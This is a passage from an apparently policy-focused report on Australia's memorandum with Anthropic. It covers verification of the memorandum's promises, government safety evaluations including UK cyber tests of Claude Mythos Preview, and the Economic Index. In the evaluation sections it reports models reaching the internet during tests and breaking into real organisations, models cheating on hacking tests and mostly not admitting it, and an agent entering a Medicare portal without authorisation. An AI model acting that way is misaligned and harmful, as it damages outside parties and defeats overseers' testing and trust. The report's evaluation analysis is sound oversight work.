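On balance, there are good reasons for the text to be non-binding, but weaker ones for it to be this vague. Speed and flexibility are reasons not to specify which models the institute would test, but they do not explain why the parties left out a contact, a yearly report or a sentence on access to models, all of which a statement of intent can contain.

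### How to tell whether each promise has been kept

The table below lists the promises in the memorandum and in Anthropic's notice, with the public evidence that would show each one was kept. The standard for safety work is deliberately low because Anthropic and the institute may have good reasons to keep findings secret. They could still disclose that an exchange took place, when, and on what subject. A promise with no public evidence is unverified, but it may still have been kept. Anthropic had already planned some of these steps, so a kept promise is not always an effect of the memorandum.

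| Promise | Where it is made | How strong it is | Public evidence that would show it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchanges with the Safety Institute | Clause 2.1 | Joint intention | Either side gives the date and subject of an exchange |
| Sharing findings on model capabilities and risks | Anthropic's notice | "Will share", outside the text | The institute confirms that it received findings Anthropic had not published |
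| Joint safety and security evaluations | Anthropic's notice | "Will participate", outside the text | A result or statement that names the model and the institute's part in the test |
| A larger presence in Australia | Clause 2.2 | "Will explore" | New offices or staff beyond those announced before 1 April |
| Research with Australian institutions, including on AI safety | Clause 2.2; Anthropic's notice | "Will explore" in the text, "will" in the notice | A named project with a university or institute, at least one of them on safety |
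| Using the Economic Index to study AI's effects | Clause 3.1 | Joint intention | A published Australian study that covers the four named sectors |
| Sharing Index data with the government | Anthropic's notice | "Will share", outside the text | A department reports receiving or using data that is not already public |
| Engagement on energy planning | Clause 3.2 | "Welcomes opportunities" | A submission or a recorded meeting on grid planning |
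| Following the Expectations | Clause 3.3 | "Will align", the firmest promise | An account of how each site, including rented capacity, meets each expectation |
| Investment in data centres and energy | Anthropic's notice | "Exploring", outside the text | A decision with a place, a capacity and a sum |
| Forecasts of infrastructure needs | Clause 4.1 | Joint intention | A published forecast, or a government plan that uses one |
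| Support for startups, education and small businesses | Clause 5.1 | Joint intention; partners "could include" two named bodies | A program with a named partner and the number of participants |
| Access to Anthropic's infrastructure | Clause 5.2 | "Intends to take steps" | Terms of access and the names of those who received it |
| Skills development for workers | Clause 5.2 | "Will promote and support" | A training program in Australia with enrolment figures |
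| AUD $3 million in API credits | Anthropic's notice | Announced as a decision, outside the text | The four institutions confirm receipt and report what they did with the credits |
| Help with AI in the public service | Clause 5.3 | "Explore opportunities" | A named use or agreement with an agency |
| Models that reflect democratic values | Clause 5.3 | "Ensuring", but only as something to explore | A published definition and test results for a named model |

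## Safety evaluations and the sharing of risk findings

Clause 2.1 of the memorandum covers "technical exchanges and collaborations" on safety. Only Anthropic's notice of the signing mentions joint evaluations. Exchanges and evaluations differ mainly in how much the government can find out for itself.

In a technical exchange, specialists from both sides share findings and methods. Anthropic might explain how it tests whether Claude can help with hacking, what the tests showed, and how it watches for misuse after release. Officials can question this account, compare it with what other companies tell them, and notice risks that Anthropic has not tested for. But they depend on the company for the facts, so if its tests missed a dangerous ability, the officials would probably miss it too.

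In a joint evaluation, government staff help test the model, so they can see it succeed or fail. They can use tests that the developer has never seen, including some based on classified knowledge, and run the same tests on models from several companies. They still rely on the developer to tell them which version they have and how it differs from the one that customers will use.

Exchanging information takes few resources and can start immediately. For an institute that was only just opening, a few good exchanges may have been more useful than a badly run test. But the government can't confirm a company's safety claims through exchanges alone.

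### A British test of a Claude model

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. The UK institute could only have tested it with Anthropic's cooperation, although it did not describe the company's part in the work. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives these designs and results:

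| Test | Task | Attempts and computing budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level "capture the flag" challenges | Break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Average of 5 runs, up to 50 million tokens each | 73% success |
| "The Last Ones" | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens each | Completed in 3 of 10 runs; average of 22 steps |
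| "Cooling Tower" | A simulated attack focused on the computers that control industrial equipment | Up to 100 million tokens | Not completed |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the token budget limits how many the model can process during an attempt. No model could complete any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the next best model on The Last Ones, completing an average of 16 steps.

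### Agreeing on scope and confidentiality

Before testing begins, the government body and the developer have to agree on which risks to test for, which version of the model to test, and who will see the results. Governments usually concentrate on areas where they know things the company does not, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. The developer wants to keep an unreleased product confidential, and the government wants to keep its tests out of the data used to train future models, because training on the tests will inflate a model's scores.

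Publication is usually the most difficult term. If the developer can block a report, the published reports will tend to be flattering, and the public will learn nothing from the absence of one. A better arrangement gives the company a fixed time to correct errors and point out trade secrets, and leaves the conclusions to the government body. In Australia, the confidentiality deed that the department sent to Anthropic in March could contain such terms, if the parties signed it.

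When a report's scope is poorly defined, it is often because the report gives only the model's brand name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested by the UK institute in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The statement "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" fitted the evidence in April but was wrong a month later.

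### Getting access to the model

A test before release can still lead the developer to delay the release, add safeguards or limit who can use the model. After release, the findings mostly serve to warn users and other agencies. Governments have tested Claude models before release since at least 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes tested one together. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US standards agency, describes that test.

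The length of access also matters, because long simulated attacks take time to build, run and check. A body that gets a model a few days before launch will mostly repeat its old tests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking American companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily for government cybersecurity tests. According to Information Age, the tests would take place up to 30 days before wider release, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

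Evaluators also need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure its abilities. The version on sale to the public will refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score may only mean that it refused. They still need the version customers will get in order to test the safeguards themselves. If a report does not distinguish refusals from failures, the evaluators probably had only ordinary access.

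Even without the memorandum, the Safety Institute could pay for Claude like any other customer and run many tests on it within Anthropic's terms of use. Evidence that the institute has tested a Claude model would therefore show that the memorandum was working only if the test involved help or access that customers don't get.

### Choosing the tests

The UK institute used two kinds of test because each has a weakness. Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score and fairly easy to repeat, but they measure skills separately. Simulated networks such as The Last Ones measure how well a model can combine dozens of steps across several computers, as an intruder must in a real attack. These networks take longer to build, and a model can get stuck for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. For example, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the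 network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

Tests are little help in comparing models when every model gets nearly full marks or when none gets any. Results are also hard to interpret without scores from earlier models. The UK institute had scores going back to 2022 models on its easier challenges, but it acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could conclude that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. It planned to build harder networks with monitoring and real-time defence.

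Evaluators must also prevent the model from acting outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how a Claude model reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during the UK institute's tests.

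The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, recommends limiting what a model is permitted to do, giving it short-lived passwords and keys, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. The warning matters most when evaluators have reduced those safeguards to see everything the model can do. A developer should ask about these precautions before giving a new institute a model with reduced safeguards.

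### Drawing out the model's full ability

The same model can score much higher when evaluators give it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or a higher token limit. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities in this way "elicitation". Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the UK institute expected it to do better with more. Its results are best read as a minimum, because a determined attacker might use more tokens. Evaluators who do too little elicitation usually set a low token limit and allow a single attempt, then state confidently that the model "cannot" do something.

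Even ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For the newer version's 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that the improvement on The Last Ones could have been luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of progress.

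Scores can also be too high if models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute found cheating in its hacking tests by all five models it examined, and that most of them did not admit it when questioned. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can break into the system. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as count its successes, and a careful report explains how they checked for cheating.

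### Reporting the findings

Most findings go to the developer and the government first, and many go no further. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years. It wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals. But when everything stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model was evaluated.

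A public summary can leave out the dangerous details and still give the model's version, the dates, the number of attempts, the budget and the limits of the tests. The Mythos Preview report has most of these. Its main omission is an account of the access and help Anthropic provided, which would help readers judge how independent the test was.

In advice to Australian businesses and government bodies on 30 April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the British report as the first independent assessment of Anthropic's newest model. Australia had signed an agreement with Anthropic on understanding new AI capabilities four weeks earlier. Relying on an ally's test was reasonable and probably faster than anything a new institute could have done, and it shows how much Australia can learn without an agreement of its own.

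### Fixing and retesting

If evaluators find a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it and let them test it again. An ability such as hacking is harder to remove, so the company may instead restrict access to the model or block certain requests. When evaluators retest, they should try new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix sometimes stops only the exact method they reported. If a company announces that it has "addressed" the findings but no one else has retested the model, the arrangement is probably weak.

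Models also need retesting when nobody has found a fault. The two versions of Mythos Preview that the UK institute tested were about a month apart, and their results differed noticeably. An agreement that lets a government test one model once will soon be out of date, so a useful agreement has to cover later versions and successors.

### The one-hour safety meeting

The most detailed public record of safety work between Anthropic and the Australian Government is a one-page agenda. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it under freedom of information law with the title "Technical AI Safety Discussion". The meeting was to run from four to five o'clock:

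- Ten minutes for introductions and the aim of the discussion.
- Fifteen minutes on model safety, evaluation and monitoring. This covered Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow) and Constitutional AI (a way of training a model with a written set of principles). It also covered how the company tests for misuse, including by having people attack its models on purpose, and what it monitors after release.
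- Fifteen minutes on reporting and work with governments, including "reporting protocols" for a possible crisis that affects public safety.
- Fifteen minutes on a subject that the department removed on national security grounds.
- Five minutes for conclusions.

The agenda is undated, but the safety meeting was probably planned for the days around the signing. On 24 March, an official emailed suggested themes for an "Anthropic safety meeting", and colleagues were still forwarding the email on 31 March. In another late March email, released separately by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Writer told Anthropic that his team was arranging meetings on copyright and safety for the following week. The department has not released any minutes, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or what came of it.

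If it did, it was a technical exchange. Fifteen minutes is enough for an overview of how Anthropic tests its models, but not to go through even one test in detail. The visible part of the agenda includes nothing about access to a model or a plan for joint testing, though the removed item might cover either.

The item on crisis reporting may have been the most useful. If Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude to attack an Australian hospital, it would need to know which agency to call, at any hour, and how much it could share. The two sides could agree on this without giving the government access to any model. The need became more obvious in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). It is not publicly known whether Anthropic and the government agreed on a reporting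 procedure.

### What the Safety Institute has done with Anthropic

Australia's AI Safety Institute has not explicitly confirmed that it works with Anthropic. The closest it has come is a line on its website about memorandums with frontier AI labs, on a page that names no company, model or project.

The same page has a section on "joint testing exercises", in which the governments in the international network of institutes try out testing methods together. These are different from joint evaluations with developers. Australia has contributed to exercises on testing models generally, on how AI works in different languages, and on AI agents. The exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published that July, more than eight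 months before the memorandum. This experience should help the institute run its own evaluations, but it is not evidence of work with Anthropic.

The government made its strongest statement in July 2026, when Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney, that the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners". He also said it was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", which suggests close access to the developers. But he did not name the models or the partners, and he mentioned neither Anthropic nor the memorandum. The institute's website uses "technical partners" for the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO. Charlton may well have meant them, in which case the institute could have been testing models that anybody can buy.

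Charlton gave more detail about the institute's other partnerships. In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI. If the British institute shares unpublished findings about Claude, Australia may learn more about Anthropic's models from its agreement with Britain than from the one with Anthropic. The Australian institute is also supporting a CSIRO project, with British partners, on how people can oversee and check capable AI systems. Results are due late in 2026.

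Neither Anthropic nor the Australian Government appears to have published a joint evaluation, joint safety paper or follow-on agreement by early December 2026. Some work may have gone unpublished, as most of the British institute's early results did, and eight months is a short time for a new institute to recruit staff, build secure systems and test a model well. Anthropic's promises to share findings and take part in joint evaluations remain unverified.

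A senator could clear up much of this at a hearing by asking whether the institute has tested any Claude model, whether it had the model before release or with reduced safeguards, and whether Anthropic has given it unpublished findings. The government could answer yes or no to each question and keep the details confidential. Mills reports that the law planned for 2027 would require independent evaluations, so the answers would also show how much practice the institute has had at them.

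### Claude Mythos Preview in Australia

The relationship had its first practical test six days after the signing, when Anthropic announced the model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. At first only the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American companies and organisations had access.

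Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies about the model but did not let them use it. The Reserve Bank and the two main financial regulators said they were watching developments closely. In April, Information Age asked the Australian Signals Directorate whether the agency had sought access and did not get a direct answer. Anthropic told the publication that it was "coordinating closely with the US government" on any international access. The company was therefore not making the decision entirely alone, so a promise of access in the memorandum might not have been enough.

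Information Age's reporting in April and June indicates that Australia did not yet have access to the model, though some readers got the impression that it did. In April, a spokesperson for Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said the government was working with "companies like Anthropic" to stay aware of new vulnerabilities. TechRadar reported this under the headline *Australia joins countries trialing Claude Mythos*, although its reporter wrote that it was unclear whether the government was using the model or only hearing about it.

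The harm from the wait is hard to estimate. When Glasswing members fix a flaw in a common operating system or web browser, Australians who install the update benefit too. But an Australian bank or power company could not use Mythos Preview to search its own private software for flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, told Information Age that people could already get similar results from publicly available models with the right software around them. He thought companies were wrong to believe they had 12 to 18 months to prepare. If he was right, Australian organisations and attackers could both use those models to look for flaws during the wait.

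On 3 June, eight weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in at least 15 countries, including Australia. A company spokesperson described access as "tightly scoped", according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*. Access was for organisations that defend critical infrastructure, or that build or run systems in sectors such as power, water, healthcare, communications, financial services and national security.

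### Who got access, and whether the memorandum helped

It is not publicly known which Australian agency received the model. The Australian Signals Directorate told Information Age that it welcomed the inclusion of the Australian Government and Australian companies. The directorate is the most likely user because it is responsible for the government's cyber defence, but it did not say that it had access. Burke's office declined to give details, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), an independent MP's summary of a news article. No report names the Safety Institute as a recipient.

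Anthropic would not name the Australian participants either, but its spokesperson told iTnews that they were free to disclose their own involvement. Any agency with access may still have security reasons not to disclose it.

None of these reports credits the memorandum with getting Australia into the program, or quotes Anthropic or the Signals Directorate as doing so. Australia would probably have been included anyway, as a close American ally with many critical systems to protect. The same expansion reportedly took in France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and several other countries, along with NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The memorandum may have made it easier for officials to reach the right people at Anthropic, but it did not get Australia into the program at the start.

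Kate Chaney instead argues in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) that the UK institute gained early access because of its much larger budget. A larger budget can pay for skilled testers, and developers have a reason to work with a body that can tell them something new about their models. But Britain also had years of experience with such tests and close intelligence ties with the United States, so funding is at most part of the explanation. Funding also does not guarantee access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released that later model without submitting it to the institute.

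Access through Glasswing also differs from a joint evaluation. A participant uses the model to find flaws in software and will learn something about its abilities by doing so. But Anthropic decides who takes part, and no public information about the program indicates that a participating government gets a version with reduced safeguards or the right to publish what it learns about the model. The Signals Directorate might be able to run careful tests with its access and share the results with the Safety Institute, which lists the Directorate as a technical partner. That would give Australia first-hand knowledge of a frontier model, but neither body has said this happened.

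## Using Anthropic's Economic Index to track AI in the Australian economy

Official surveys of AI rely on what workers and businesses remember and choose to report, while Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do. When it announced the signing, Anthropic promised to share data from its Economic Index with the government, a commitment that goes further than clause 3.1. Amodei has forecast heavy job losses in office work, so the government had good reason to want early evidence. The Index can provide some, although it describes individual users of Claude much better than it describes the Australian economy.

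### From conversations to statistics

Each edition of the Index starts with a random sample of conversations. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, from the week of 5 to 12 February. A single week can be unrepresentative. For example, the share of coursework had fallen since November, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day.

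Claude then labels each conversation by answering set questions, such as whether it was for work, coursework or personal use, what the user got from it (a report, an email, a piece of code), and how much the user left for Claude to decide. Claude also groups similar requests, then combines those groups into broader ones. For example, requests for help with cover letters become part of a larger group on job applications. Anthropic's researchers work with the totals, not the text of individual conversations, and filter out some categories to protect users' privacy.

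Anthropic connects the conversations with jobs by matching them to O*NET, a US Government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The match shows the kind of work being done but not the user's occupation. If a shop owner asks Claude to repair the shop's website, the conversation counts as computing work. In Anthropic's survey of users for the June edition, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

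Anthropic also separates "automation", in which people hand a task to Claude, from "augmentation", in which they work on it with Claude. It counts two patterns as automation: giving Claude an instruction with little further input, and sending the result back for changes. Augmentation covers working through a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning. The boundary is less obvious than the names suggest, since Anthropic's example of automation includes a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, which many people would call working together.

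Anthropic identifies the country each conversation came from by its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, according to Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a copy of Anthropic's documentation for its September 2025 data. This method can assign travellers and people who hide their location with software to the wrong country. Anthropic left countries with fewer than 200 sampled conversations out of its rankings because their figures would be too uncertain.

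### The usage index

A large country will usually have more Claude conversations than a small one, so in September 2025 Anthropic introduced a measure that adjusts for population:

usage index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of people aged 15 to 64

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, whose value of 2.1 means about twice the expected use.

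Australia's value in March 2026 was 4.11. The country has about 0.33% of the world's working-age people, roughly 17.5 million out of 5.3 billion. If Anthropic had calculated the value by dividing Australia's share of Claude use by that percentage, Australia would have accounted for about 1.4% of Claude use (4.11 × 0.33%).

However, Anthropic put Australia's share of use at 1.6%, which implies a population share of about 0.39%. The September 2025 figures, 1.9% of use and an index of 4.10, imply 0.46%. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, above all China, which makes each remaining country's share larger. The September figures for the United States fit this explanation, since they imply a population share of about 6% when the true figure is a little over 4%. It is unclear why the implied Australian share changed between the two editions.

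A smaller total population lowers every country's index in the same proportion, so the ranking within an edition stays the same. With the whole world as the base, Australia's index in March would have been nearly 5.

### Third, fourth, seventh and first

Within a year, Australia held four different places in the ranking:

| When people used Claude | Edition | Australia's rank | Usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
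| August 2025 | September 2025 | Third | 4.10 |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | Fourth (probably) | Not stated in Anthropic's notice |
| February 2026 | March 2026 | Seventh | 4.11 |
| April and May 2026 | June 2026 | First | More than 6 |

The first of these is the ranking in the National AI Plan. Anthropic's notice of 10 March ranked Australia fourth, based on its "latest Economic Index", which was then the January edition. The March edition came out two weeks later, so the Australian Treasury (2026) had newer data when it ranked Australia seventh of 116 countries in its brief for Chalmers dated 30 March. Both rankings were probably correct at the time.

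Australia's index hardly changed, although its rank fell from third to seventh. Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, all below 3.7 in September, had overtaken Australia by February, while Singapore and Israel stayed ahead. The index is also hard to interpret because the population base appears to have changed. Australia's share of all Claude use fell from 1.9% to 1.6%, although the number of Australian conversations may still have grown as Claude gained users worldwide.

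*Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported the jump to first place, drawing partly on an Anthropic media briefing. The jump could reflect a real surge in use after February, when the company opened an office and received a lot of Australian publicity. But Anthropic had also changed its sampling and combined ordinary chats with Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, so the rise from about 4 to more than 6 isn't reliable evidence that use grew by 50% in three months. A minister citing a ranking should give the month of the data, or cite the index instead.

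### What Australians use Claude for

The fullest account is Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), a country brief that the company published with the announcement of the memorandum. It uses the February sample, in which 46% of Australian conversations were for work, 47% were personal and 7% were for coursework. General coding help made up 13.5%, compared with 16.8% worldwide. Australians used Claude more for workplace correspondence, business documents, financial guidance and organising their personal lives.

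The Treasury told Chalmers that the most common tasks were drafting emails, working on academic assignments and troubleshooting IT problems. This is consistent with the low figure for coursework, because people use Claude for hundreds of things and even a leading task can be a small part of the total. But the list makes coursework seem like a larger share of Australian use than it is.

At the signing, Anthropic called Australia's range of tasks "the most diverse among English-speaking nations". The evidence is that the 100 most common tasks made up 47.3% of Australian use, compared with 47.7% in the United States, 48.3% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada and 52.3% worldwide. A lower share means more varied use. Australia's share is only 0.4 percentage points below that of the United States, and the comparison leaves out New Zealand and Ireland because Anthropic observed fewer than 100 distinct tasks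 in each. It would be safer to say that Australian use is about as diverse as American use.

The typical Australian task was also fairly short. Anthropic estimated that it would take a skilled professional 2.7 hours without AI, compared with an average of 3.3 hours across countries. According to Tarre, 54.5% of Australian use in the June data was augmentation, compared with 51.4% worldwide. Anthropic presented this as a sign that Australians stay involved in their work. The difference is small and depends on how Claude sorts some very similar conversations, so it is weak evidence about whether AI will replace Australian workers.

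Use varies a lot within Australia. Anthropic calculated a usage index for each state and territory relative to the national average. Only New South Wales (1.20) and Victoria (1.19) were above 1. Western Australia scored 0.68, Tasmania 0.32 and the Northern Territory 0.12. The Australian Capital Territory was also below average. Anthropic suggested this might be due to barriers to adoption in the public service, which would be relevant to the officials working on clause 5.3.

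The smallest of these figures rest on very little data. Australia's 1.6% of a million conversations is about 16,000. The Northern Territory had 0.1% of those, or about 16 conversations, so a few heavy users there could have doubled its result. Tasmania had about 100, which is roughly the minimum Anthropic required for each state in its September 2025 ranking of American states.

### The four sectors

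The four sectors in clause 3.1 (natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services) are industries, but the Index classifies work by task. Accountants at a mining company and a hospital look the same in the data, and neither counts towards their employer's industry. Anthropic would have to add information about employers to produce figures for each sector.

The best clue about AI use in natural resources is how Claude use varies by state. Western Australia depends heavily on mining and has the highest output per person of any state, yet its use of Claude is low. Anthropic attributes this to the state having relatively few workers in the occupations that use Claude most. This is plausible, and construction and extraction workers are also scarce among Claude users worldwide. But low Claude use is weak evidence of how much AI the mining industry uses. A company can use AI to schedule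 trucks or interpret drilling results without its employees using a chatbot, and it may well have bought the system from another company.

The country brief has no figures on agriculture. Many farmers run their own businesses and may use ordinary consumer accounts, so the sample probably includes some of them. But a farmer's request for help with a loan application would fall under business documents or financial guidance. Only questions specific to farming, such as how to treat a crop disease, would point to the industry, and these may be too rare to show up in the Australian sample, in which Anthropic observed 171 distinct job tasks, compared with 3,258 worldwide.

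Many Australian conversations with Claude are about health, but they come mostly from people with personal health questions rather than from healthcare workers. Health and well-being support made up a larger share of use in Australia than globally, by 1.8 percentage points. Anthropic counts this as personal use, and worldwide, medical questions become more common at weekends. The data could show that Australians are consulting Claude before or instead of a doctor, which a health department would want to know, but not whether hospitals are using AI to write clinical notes or read scans.

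Financial services should be the easiest of the four to follow because so much of the work is reading, writing and calculation. Anthropic suggests that New South Wales and Victoria lead partly because they have many finance workers. But "financial guidance" can include people asking about their own savings. Automated trading and related work at least doubled its share of use through Anthropic's programming interface between November and February, but the company published no national breakdown. Commonwealth Bank, a large customer, could greatly increase its use of Claude without visibly changing the Australian figures.

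### What the Index misses

The Index covers only Anthropic's products. Australia's usage index would rise if people switched from ChatGPT to Claude, and fall if they switched the other way, even if their total use of AI stayed the same. A national statistic on AI needs to include all the main suppliers, or at least show how Claude's users differ from other AI users.

The Index's largest gap is business use. Its country figures for September 2025 covered only the Free and Pro plans, which are for individuals. Its data on the programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, is not broken down by country. That data also covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, and many companies buy access to Claude from a cloud provider instead. Australian banks and government agencies that must keep their data in the country are especially likely to buy it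 this way, since Anthropic plans to serve them at first through partners' facilities. The Index may therefore miss the organisations whose decisions matter most for Australian jobs.

The gap also distorts trends. Programmers have been moving from the chat window to Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long programming tasks by itself. As they move, coding makes up a smaller share of conversations on Claude.ai, and someone who saw only those conversations could wrongly conclude that programmers were losing interest in AI.

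More use does not necessarily mean higher productivity. The Index counts a report written by Claude the same way whether it wins a contract or nobody reads it. Claude also estimates how long tasks would take without AI and judges whether conversations succeeded, and neither measure includes the time people spend correcting mistakes afterwards. In the survey for the June edition, 86% of about 9,700 respondents reported that AI had made their work faster, but they were regular Claude users who had chosen to answer. Roughly 30% worked in computing, and only 12% were women. If Australians took part in proportion to their use, perhaps 150 to 250 responded, too few to study even one of the four sectors.

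Finally, Anthropic is measuring the effects of its own product. It benefits when governments and customers believe that Claude is popular and useful, and it chooses the questions, the labels and the publication dates. This does not make the figures false. The company publishes much of the data behind its reports, and some of its findings are unwelcome. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Conversations with Claude could not have shown the reduction in hiring, because they do not record the people a company chose not to hire.

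### Checking the data against official surveys

Anthropic has already combined the Index with official statistics. The country brief uses population and state output figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and Anthropic's September 2025 documentation lists the US government's Business Trends and Outlook Survey among its outside sources. Australian officials could also combine the Index with detailed survey records that Anthropic does not have access to.

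Officials would first need to match the American list of tasks to Australian occupations. This is easy for some occupations, such as software developers, but others need judgement because a job with the same title may involve different duties in the two countries. Officials could then use what Anthropic calls "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, to group Australian occupations by high, medium or low exposure.

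The Bureau's Labour Force Survey would show what happened to employment and hours in each group. The comparison should start several years before Claude became popular, because some occupations were already shrinking. It should also separate younger workers from older ones, because a fall in hiring would affect new entrants first. Suppose employment of people under 25 fell by 8% in highly exposed office jobs and by 2% in similar jobs with low exposure. The difference would justify further investigation, but it would not prove that AI was the cause. Higher interest rates or a cut in public spending could also affect one group more than the other.

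Officials could also test the Index against business surveys that ask companies in the four sectors whether they use AI from any supplier, what they use it for, and whether they have changed their hiring plans. If many mining companies reported heavy use of AI while Claude use in Western Australia stayed low, the Index would be a poor guide to that industry. If the survey results and the Index moved together for several years in financial services, officials could use the Index, whose main advantage is speed, as an early signal for that sector between surveys.

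Measuring AI's effect on productivity would take longer. Officials would need to link companies' answers about AI to their output, wages and hours over several years, and compare early adopters with similar companies that adopted AI later. Claude data could help show when AI was used and for what kinds of tasks, but evidence of any productivity gain would have to come from the companies' results.

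### What Anthropic has shared with the government

Neither Anthropic nor the government has publicly identified any unpublished Index data that the company shared. The figures in the Treasury's brief match the public ones. The country brief for Australia is also public, and it is not evidence of special treatment, because Anthropic produced a similar one for India using its November 2025 data. Anthropic may have shared data privately, particularly if the data included information about business customers. A department could confirm that it had received such data without revealing the contents.

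No joint analysis of the four sectors appears to have been published by early December 2026. In November, the recent work on Anthropic's *Economics* page covered subjects such as robots and scientists' use of Claude. In mid-November, Anthropic still dated the Index's public dashboard 26 June. An official who relied on it would have been using data from the spring to judge a technology that had since changed a great deal. Anthropic could easily share figures more often, which would make the promise worth more.

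Officials could also ask to choose the research questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed it independently. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that AI developers often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

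The same arrangement could work for the Treasury or the Bureau of Statistics, with two changes. At Australia's February share of use, a global sample of 250,000 would contain only about 4,000 Australian conversations, so officials would need a sample drawn from Australia alone. They would also need data on businesses. Anthropic excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, and those using the programming interface, from the pilot. Including them would require strong protection for commercial secrets, and perhaps their consent. Anthropic could start by asking a few large Australian customers in the four sectors to take part, and publish totals only where no single company dominates them.

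## The AUD $3 million in Claude credits for research institutions

In its notice of the signing, Anthropic also announced a gift of 3 million Australian dollars in API credits, which are prepaid use of Claude through its programming interface. The gift is not part of the memorandum. It goes to four institutions: the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, Murdoch Children's Research Institute (MCRI) in Melbourne and Curtin University in Perth.

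The credits come from AI for Science, a program Anthropic started in May 2025. Its first grants were worth up to US$20,000 over six months, according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*. The four Australian institutions received an average of about US$520,000 each, at the exchange rate in Anthropic's notice.

Anthropic did not publish how it split the credits among the four institutions. ANU (2026) mentioned a donation of AUD $500,000, but it is unclear whether this covers the whole university or only its School of Computing. If it covers the whole university, the other three share AUD $2.5 million. Anthropic also did not explain in its notice how it chose the four or how long they have to use the credits. The University of Toronto Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* describes a more open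 plan to distribute Anthropic's credits by competition.

### The research projects

Dan Andrews and his team at ANU's John Curtin School of Medical Research use Claude to analyse genetic sequencing data and help diagnose rare diseases. They are building software that captures what specialists have learned over decades, so that a diagnosis depends less on whether the right specialist is available.

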